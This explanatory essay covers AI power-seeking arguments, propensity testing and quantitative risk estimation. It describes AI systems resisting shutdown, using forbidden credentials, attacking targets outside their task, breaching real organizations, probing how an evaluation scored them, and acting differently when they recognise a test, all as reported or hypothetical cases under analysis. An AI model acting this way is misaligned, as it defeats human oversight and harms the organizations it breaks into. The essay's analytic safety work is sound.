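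The machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate no more of them if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and it could calculate more with extra computers. People own the computers and can reach the switch, so the machine has a reason to get them out of the way, even though harming them is not its goal. The thesis is meant to supply step 5 by explaining how harmless-looking final goals could still lead to a conflict over means.

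Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals stay out of trouble, but nobody feels a drive to do it. Likewise, a machine would protect itself because its plan required it. Even a goal that sounds modest, such as making 32 paperclips, may not limit an agent's demand for resources. After making them, it could use more and more equipment to check that there were 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

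The qualifications in Bostrom's paper matter for present systems. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them, or whose rivals already hold everything within reach. More intelligence isn't always useful either. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom's most dramatic predictions are about a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition, so they assume the kind of power that step 4 is supposed to establish.

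He also warns against trusting good behaviour that is only a means to something else. While the pi machine depends on people, it may get the most digits by cooperating with them. If it could later get more digits without them, its behaviour would change at once. A weak system's clean record would then be little evidence of how that system would behave with more power.

### A robot and its off switch

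Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. As an illustration, suppose a robot can either let its owner switch it off or stay on and go to the kitchen, the hall or the study, where it will remain. Suppose also that nobody knows what the robot values, so every ranking of these four outcomes is equally likely.

There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes. Being switched off comes top in six of them, and one of the rooms comes top in the other 18. Staying on is therefore the best choice in three cases out of four. If staying on gives the robot a choice of n outcomes, the chance is:

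$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 99 outcomes to choose from, the figure rises to 99 per cent. The robot resists the switch because it can reach its favourite outcome only by staying on, not because it fears death.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position roughly by how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many possible goals. Suppose the robot's value for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its average result is 0.5 if it is off and 0.75 if it can pick its favourite room, so staying on gives it more power.

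Their theorems cover far more complicated cases. In them, the world is a set of states, each with a reward, and actions move the agent from one state to another. Across all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards among the states, the option that leads to more end states is best at least as often as the alternative, provided the connections between states have certain symmetries. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. If the rewards were shuffled, avoiding the ghost would therefore tend to be the best move, even though most of the new reward schemes would not resemble the real game's. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, which a temporary detour does not reduce.

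The share depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the modeller divided each room into ten parking spots and counted each spot as an outcome, the robot's chance of preferring to stay on would rise from 75 to about 97 per cent, even though nothing about the robot or the house had changed. The robot would be more likely than not to prefer staying on under either count, but the 75 per cent is not a measurement of risk.

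### From random goals to trained systems

Nobody trains a robot by choosing its goals at random. Suppose training makes 95 per cent of robots value being off above everything else whenever their owners ask for it, and leaves the other 5 per cent with random goals. Three quarters of the robots with random goals, or about 4 per cent of all the robots, would resist being switched off. But if training made every robot value finishing its chores above all else, and the chores were unfinished, they might all resist. We can't tell from the theorem which of these results a given training method will produce.

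Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. They also acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies (rules of behaviour that earn as much reward as possible), and that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), deals with much of the second difficulty by extending the results to many ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected value of the outcomes. The results depend on whether changing some setting would redirect the system from one outcome to another, so a mediocre planner could have the same tendency as a perfect one.

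It remains unclear what a trained system is aiming at. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward function used to train them. This condition may not hold, because engineers use rewards to adjust a model, and the resulting model may not pursue reward. Similarly, a child whose parents pay her for good marks in history may come to love money, history, or neither.

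Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a more basic objection to Bostrom's wording, which goes from claiming that power would help with many goals to claiming that agents will pursue it. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. To predict catastrophe, a defender of the argument has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

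Gallow makes a similar point about himself in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the time it would take matters more to him than the money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, since a state may also care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

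Defenders can reply that states also hold back because their rivals could retaliate, and a superintelligence might have no such rival. They can add that, according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone won't give a system concern for people. These replies leave disaster possible, but they don't show that it is the normal result. That depends on what other goals the system has and how much it would lose by taking power.

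Gallow also tests the thesis by granting that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires and asking what she would probably choose. If she makes a single decision between two acts, with no further choices to follow, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose the robot stays on but its owner carries it to one of the three rooms, picked at random. The robot now has to compare the value of being off with the average value of the three rooms, and with random values, each is equally likely to be higher. The three-in-four result depended on the robot being able to choose a room after staying on.

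When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a mild bias towards those that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, she has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the act with the most certain consequences and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the one with the least certain. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive improvement. For example, Sia might be so disruptive that staying alive would leave more to chance than dying, and if she wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would slow her down.

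Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and he asks for less speculation and more careful empirical work. Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the thesis. Tarsney assumes an agent that always maximizes its expected value and has random final goals. If one path offers everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. Staying on is roughly such a path, because an agent that stays on can usually get the results of being off by doing nothing. If a path widens the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to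 take it and would accept some risk to do so. For example, a robot that values being off at 0.5 and being in its favourite room at 0.75 would accept up to a one-in-three risk of a worthless outcome for the chance to stay on.

Tarsney also proves that when options open some possibilities and close others, as in most real choices, no general notion of power can rank them unless the agent's goals are specified. Suppose an agent could copy itself onto more computers but would lose its operators' trust if it did. Whether copying itself would increase its power depends on whether its goals require computers or trust. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, who would have to give up little to get it. That agrees with Bostrom's emphasis on a superintelligence without serious opponents. The thesis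 is therefore a reason to worry about letting any system come within reach of overwhelming power, but it gives little guidance about what an ordinary office agent will do.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Patel found that his definition of intelligence came close to a definition of power. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find that the meaning of "intelligence" also shifts between the two premises of what they call the standard argument. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, which they think is plausible only for general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a given goal. If the word has different meanings in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

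Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program is like the soldier, and however well it plays, it never considers anything beyond the board. To become an existential threat, it would have to think beyond the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can think of this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Nobody has explained why such a system would never reconsider its goal.

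The best reply is that understanding a reason doesn't make an agent act on it. A con man knows that his victims will suffer, and he may use that knowledge to choose them. Müller and Cannon say this reply needs its own defence, because several traditions in ethics hold that really knowing what is right provides a motive to do it. Bostrom's answer that an excellent planner could lack a moral faculty is one such defence, but it only describes a possibility.

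Reflection may also fail to produce good goals. People reflect on their aims and still disagree, partly because they judge each aim by others they already have. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore weakens a confident prediction that a superintelligence would keep a silly goal more than it weakens a warning that it might. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. The dispute is also less abstract than it was in 2021, because language models can fluently discuss whether something matters more than winning at Go, and testers can check whether such considerations affect what the models do.

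### Three things people call autonomy

The word "autonomous" causes a similar confusion about agents, and each of its three meanings needs its own evidence.

| What "autonomous" means | Question to ask | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at long tasks | Can it finish the job without help? | Success rates on long tasks |
| Permission and access | What may it do unsupervised, and what can it reach? | Passwords, accounts and rules about approval |
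| Self-chosen aims | Does it pursue ends that nobody gave it? | Behaviour that continues when instructions and incentives change |

Ability, goals and permission to act don't always occur together. A simple trading program may have permission to move millions of pounds without being able to do anything else. A prisoner has his own goals and perhaps many skills, but is allowed to do very little. OpenAI's coding agents have both skill and access, but researchers choose their tasks.

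People often mistake evidence of skill for evidence that an agent chooses its own aims. A time horizon of 12 hours, for example, doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long or would spend a day on its own projects. METR supplied every task behind the figure. A longer horizon does mean that an agent could carry a harmful plan further if it had one, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to have one.

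An agent can also choose its own means to a goal that someone gave it. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill, and the agent deletes the backups. Nobody told it to do that, so it seems to be acting independently. A tester could check by asking the same agent to make the system more reliable instead. If it now keeps the backups, the best explanation is that it deleted them to serve the original request. If it still deletes them whatever anyone asks, and the tester can rule out a misunderstanding, there is stronger evidence that it has an aim of its own. Instrumental convergence is about self-chosen means, which can do harm even when a person set the final goal.

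### Testing what a model tends to do

To measure propensity, testers put a model in a situation where it could do something unwanted and count how often it does. Suppose an agent has to process invoices by five o'clock. A shared folder contains a manager's password, and the instructions forbid the agent to use it. The testers run the scenario 200 times, and the agent uses the password in 12 runs, or 6 per cent. With that many runs, the true rate for this scenario could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 per cent.

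The testers should also run one version without the deadline and another without the prohibition. If the agent uses the password just as often when doing so isn't forbidden, it may have overlooked the instruction. If it stops using the password when there is no deadline, the pressure to finish probably explains its behaviour. If it can't work out how to log in, its score of zero reflects a lack of ability rather than good conduct.

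A test with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. If the agent never used the password in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. If companies gave it a million similar jobs a day, it would commit 15,000 violations a day at that rate. Testers can run more trials, but real jobs will also vary in ways that the scenario doesn't.

Testers use artificial scenarios to see rare behaviour without waiting months for it. Some scenarios leave the model no honest way to finish its task. They show what the model does in that situation, but how often the behaviour occurs there doesn't apply to ordinary use. Others tell the model to reach its goal at any cost. These partly measure obedience, because a model that breaks a rule may just be following the stronger instruction.

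A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Suppose it does so in 60 per cent of runs and breaks the rule in 1 per cent of those, but breaks it in 10 per cent of the runs that it takes for real work. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6 per cent, which is less than half the rate in the runs that seemed real. A test can also overstate the rate in real work if the model takes the scenario for fiction and plays the villain because nothing is at stake. Testers can look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning it there.

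Realistic scenarios reduce these problems, and records of real use avoid some of them. Neither rules out the agent Bostrom warned about, which cooperates only while it depends on people. Although testers can imitate an opportunity to take a password, they can't convincingly imitate an opportunity to take over a country.

### Whether unwanted behaviour grows with ability

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Readers should check whether a finding is about ability or propensity. For example, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This finding is about what people could do with the model and doesn't show that the model would attack anyone unasked.

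Rates are also hard to compare between models, because the tests often change from one system card to the next and a stronger model may recognize more of them as tests. Even a lower rate may not mean fewer incidents. If a new model breaks rules half as often per task as the old one but people give it four times as many tasks, the number of violations doubles.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared two models in simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the more capable model, so the result looks like evidence that unwanted behaviour grows with ability.

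Those figures count only completed attacks, though, which depend on both a model's propensity to attempt an attack and its skill in carrying one out. If both models made an attempt in 40 per cent of runs, Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in about 16 per cent, and the whole difference came from skill. But the difference would be entirely one of propensity if both succeeded in 73 per cent of their attempts, with Astra trying in 40 per cent of runs and Sol in about 9 per cent. A count of attempts would help to separate the two explanations. The rate of completed attacks, which rose more than fourfold, matters most to someone whose computers are among the targets.

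Other evidence also suggests that greater ability doesn't bring restraint. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. But successive models differ in training as well as ability, and we can't tell from a few models from one company which of these explains their behavior. A developer that rewarded models for finishing tasks and seldom penalized them for exceeding their scope could produce the same behavior at any level of ability.

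Some unauthorized actions have happened outside simulations. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Access seems to be part of the explanation, since the way people had set up the tests let the models reach real organizations.

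The most serious case on record began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August report found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. METR was cautious about the motive, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted. If METR is right, the agents were seeking information that might help them do well at a task people had set, rather than acting out of hostility to Hugging Face. That is the kind of instrumental goal Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though on a much smaller scale than a takeover.

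The incident is poor evidence that the agents had final goals of their own or that they were safe. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in whatever the agents' goals were. A company deciding what an agent may access therefore can't rely only on finding no sign of malice. It also has to consider what the agent might do with that access to finish an ordinary job.

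## Estimating harm from capability, access and defences

Estimating the harm from an AI system takes the same kinds of information as pricing a burglary policy. An insurer needs to know how skilful the local burglars are, how many there are, how good the locks are and what is in the house. A threat model sets out this information for one kind of harm, describing step by step who or what causes it, by what route and against what defences. Capability is one factor in the estimate, so the estimated harm can be low even when capability is high.

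### Attempts, success and damage

For one threat model, the expected damage in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage that a success does. The total risk is the sum over all the threat models:

$$R = \sum_j N_j \times P_j(a, c, d) \times D_j$$

Here j stands for one threat model, N for the number of attempts in a year and D for the damage from each success. The chance of success, P, depends on the attacker's ability (a) and access (c), and on the defences (d). The marginal risk of AI is this sum with AI minus the sum without it.

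Suppose criminals try 10,000 times a year to trick small firms into paying false invoices. Two per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the firm £5,000. An AI model that writes convincing emails then makes attempts cheaper and more likely to succeed.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Expected loss | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 2% | £1,000,000 | none |
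| AI open to everyone | 15,000 | 3% | £2,250,000 | £1,250,000 |
| AI open to one attacker in five | 11,000 | 2.3% | £1,250,000 | £250,000 |
| AI open to everyone, but banks phone to confirm payments | 15,000 | 1.5% | £1,125,000 | £125,000 |

The model is equally capable in the last three rows, yet its marginal risk varies tenfold. The last figure also depends on what would have happened without AI. If the banks would have started phoning anyway, the loss without AI would have been only £500,000, and the marginal risk would be £625,000.

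When the AI itself is the attacker, the number of attempts depends on its propensity to attempt harm. An agent that does a million jobs a year and tries something harmful in one job in 100,000 makes ten attempts a year. This threat would not exist without AI, so all of the risk counts as marginal risk.

AI companies don't all use the same baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of OpenAI's thresholds measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, but the company also considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses risk. A company that compares its new model only with its rivals' latest models will usually find little marginal risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected damage by 10 per cent, each increase looks minor,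 but together they multiply the expected damage by about 2.6.

A comparison also doesn't show whether the baseline was acceptable. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often compare an AI system with a human or automated system that nobody has formally certified.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of damage

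A benchmark score is evidence only of ability. To estimate damage from it, someone has to judge how much that ability would change the number of attempts, their success and their cost. The organization SaferAI has asked experts to make these judgements one at a time. Its first such study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles.

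Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The researchers choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and break the attack into steps that must all succeed. They use past incidents and published statistics to estimate each term for an attacker without AI. Then they ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed at a given step if a certain task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

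Because the terms are multiplied together, small increases in several of them can greatly increase the expected damage. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so that 6.25 per cent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 70 per cent, 12.25 per cent of attempts succeed. If it also leads to 50 per cent more attempts, the expected damage is 2.9 times as high.

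In one check on whether its reviewers were paying attention, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities it sent to an expert and invented reasons to support them. He objected to all three. This shows that an expert can spot a planted error, but not that the other nine figures were right.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage from seven of them. The largest increase was for phishing (sending deceptive emails) by amateurs. The estimated damage fell for the other two, one of which was espionage by the most capable states. One reason given was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers think the way the estimates were made accounts for part of the fall.

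Those estimates are fragile. The researchers approached 43 experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts. On the ransomware scenario, which the models also assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the models did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups roughly agreed on the chance that each step would succeed. They disagreed mainly about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which are the hardest terms to estimate from a test of a model's skill.

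The models also leave out improvements in defences, which makes the estimates too high if defenders adapt. Two other simplifications could make the estimates too low. The method treats the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. It also captures uncertainty about average damage better than rare disasters. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

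Estimating harm is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. If one person predicts that AI will lead to ten times as much damage from cybercrime and another predicts 10 per cent more, later figures may show who was right. They may never find out if they argue only over whether AI makes cybercrime "significantly" worse.

Figures for total losses may be too imprecise to show smaller differences in harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. Most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They put annual losses without AI at $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could reliably detect an extra $68 billion in the annual total.

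This limits what we can conclude from an argument reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet launched without causing a cyber catastrophe. That is good evidence against a forecast of immediate disaster, but there could still have been thousands of extra frauds that nobody traced to AI.

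### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biology offers the clearest case of a high score that didn't carry over to practical work. A leading model outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions published in 2025. But the test involves no hands-on work, and an expert knows which question to ask and can recognize a bad answer. For both reasons, such results are weaker evidence than many people think that AI could give a novice an expert's skills.

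Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. The researchers compared two groups because a person can't do the same task for the first time twice. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half the internet alone and half the internet plus the leading language models of summer 2025. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks, the novices worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

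Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, which 4 of the 77 people with AI completed (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI had given novices anything like an expert's skill, the group with AI should have done obviously better.

The result is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Other measures suggest some benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and on one, growing cells, it succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

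Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.4 on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI probably raised the chance of success by about two fifths, but it might have more than doubled the chance or lowered it by a quarter.

A modest uplift per task can become a large one over a whole project. If a project has five independent steps and AI helps equally with each, the uplift for the project is:

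$$1.4^5 \approx 5.4$$

The same calculation gives about 0.2 at the bottom of the interval and more than 120 at the top. The trial is therefore consistent with AI making a five-step project anywhere from about a fifth as likely to succeed to over a hundred times as likely.

The top of that range is impossible for many projects, because no probability can exceed one. On the cell-growing task, 55 per cent of the novices succeeded without AI, so the uplift there could be at most 1.8. The extremes also assume that the estimate is wrong by the same amount at every step. The trial's results also give a reason to doubt that uplifts can be multiplied across steps. Multiplying an uplift of 1.4 across the three core tasks would give about 2.7, but the researchers estimated 1.32 with their model. Success on one task wasn't independent of success on another, since some people are better at laboratory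 work, and AI didn't help equally with every task.

Even a correct factor of five has to be applied to the right baseline. If each of five steps has a 20 per cent chance of success, the project succeeds about once in 3,100 attempts. If each step becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the project succeeds about once in 580. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people try and how much damage one success would do. In the worst cases, the damage would be so great that even a very small probability matters.

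Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence. Some stages of a project mainly require information, while others require materials, equipment and practical skill, and existing tests mostly measure the first kind. If AI raised the chance of success at one information-based stage from 50 to 100 per cent, the whole project would become only twice as likely to succeed.

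The trial doesn't show that later models are safe. The models of 2026 are more capable, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, though doing so is an easy way to get better advice. The trial also didn't include specialized biology tools or laboratory automation. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial tested novices, whereas Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5, released about a year later, concerned well-resourced attackers.

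Uplift may also be smaller outside the trial, because the organizers supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. A person acting alone wouldn't have that help. The trial is good evidence that an AI with a high score on a virology test didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it doesn't show much about an expert team in 2026.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

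An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack without any physical work, so testers can measure much more of the attack directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, through 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

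AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved.

These results are much closer to real harm than a quiz score, because the agent has to link many actions and recover from mistakes. But each attempt begins with the agent already inside the network. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access.

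A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of its attacks on an undefended network, and a real network's defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it at each of the 32 steps. The agent then has about a 19 per cent chance (0.95 to the 32nd power) of getting through every step without being stopped, which cuts its success rate to about 12 per cent. If only one attempt in five gets into the network, about 2 per cent of attempts succeed.

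That is still a serious threat if attempts are cheap, because an attacker who can afford 1,000 of them would expect more than 20 successes. Agents might also learn to make fewer of the moves that defenders notice. The calculation is a good reason not to use the 60 per cent as the chance of a real break-in, but it can't show that well-defended companies are safe.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says that models cannot yet independently complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. AISI was more careful in its report on Mythos Preview, saying that it couldn't tell whether the model could do this because it hadn't tested the model against such a target. Tests on a range without defenders can't show that a model is unable to complete an attack on a defended network.

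Access to a capability can widen even when the best model stays restricted. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because no company controls who uses them. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, restricting access to a closed model gives defenders time but doesn't remove the risk.

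Defenders can use that time because the same ability helps them. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of their research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on who uses it first and how quickly they act on what they find.

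### Capability thresholds

Aviation regulators limit risk directly. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Engineers can check such a limit because they know how often parts fail. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, so most of them instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are required.

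This lets a company test a model before release without first estimating how many attackers exist or how they will behave. If the company has named the threshold in advance, outsiders can also ask why it released a model above that threshold without the promised safeguards.

A model with tools reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Both conditions concern what the model can do, not how many people would use it for an attack or how much damage they would cause.

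Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to do the same with weapons that could cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Both thresholds depend on how much the model adds to what people could do without it, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has crossed them.

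The word "significantly" leaves a lot of room for judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1, as a precaution. In April 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2. But Anterola and colleagues report that the company also admitted that many models already give such attackers "significant help" if the wording is taken at face value. It considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a threshold if the company can decide afterwards what the threshold meant.

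To make thresholds easier to check, Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger for cyber safeguards. A model would cross it by completing The Last Ones at all, within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. With the method they name, however, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one completion is still enough. Requiring, say, three completions in 20 attempts would protect better against luck.

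They also complain that GPT-5.5 triggered formal safeguards at OpenAI in April 2026, while the stronger Mythos Preview triggered none at Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold. That is a fair objection to the rules, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic ignored the danger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software when it announced the model. Without a threshold, however, outsiders have no promise to check a company's actions against.

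### What it means to show that a model can't

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harmful thing. If the chance of success is zero, the expected damage from that threat is zero, however many people try and however much damage a success would do. The developer then doesn't have to show that the model is well-behaved or that its users are honest.

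Proof that the model can do a dangerous task doesn't show that it will cause harm. As with the locksmith, skill isn't evidence of bad intentions. But a developer whose model passes a test for a dangerous capability loses its simplest argument for safety, that the model lacks the capability, and needs another one, such as evidence that its safeguards work.

Discovering that the model has the skill should raise the estimate of the risk. Someone who had thought there was an even chance that the model lacked it should now double their estimate of the damage from that threat. But the doubled estimate may still be small, depending on the other terms.

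Inability is also hard to prove. If a model fails all of ten attempts at a cyber range, its true success rate could still be about 26 per cent. The model might also do better with a larger token budget. AISI found that models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further improvement beyond it. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that a model may change without notice to the companies building on it. An argument from inability therefore covers only one route to harm, at the level of effort the testers made, and only until somebody changes the model or its tools.

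### Acting on capability alone

High capability doesn't show that harm is likely, which gives a company a reason to wait for evidence about the other terms before paying for safeguards. One argument against waiting is that those terms are hard to measure. Tests of propensity can miss behaviour that is rare or that appears only when a model has real power, and nobody has a list of the people who would misuse it. Capability is fairly easy to test by comparison, and a company can test it before anyone outside has used the model.

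Access can also change suddenly. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. A safety argument based on restricted access then fails, while one based on the model's inability to cause the harm would still hold, at least until the thief trained the model further.

A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't undo a release once people have downloaded the weights. Suppose safeguards cost £20 million, and there is one chance in 1,000 that releasing the model without them leads to £100 billion of damage. The expected loss is £100 million, so the safeguards are worth buying even if they prevent only a quarter of it. At one chance in a million, the expected loss is £100,000, far less than the safeguards cost. Acting on capability alone therefore still means guessing the rest of the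 formula, though the guess can be rough when the possible damage is large enough.

The main objection is that precautions mostly burden people who mean no harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the company's threshold. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them intend harm. A filter that stops nine of the ten but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everyone else will also block about 10,000 honest users, some of whom may be working on vaccines. Restricting a model that is good at finding software flaws also keeps it from people who would fix those flaws.

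A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. A company can reduce the disruption from false alarms by making its first response limited and reversible. For example, instead of cancelling a release, it could restrict the new model to known customers for a few months while it tests the safeguards.

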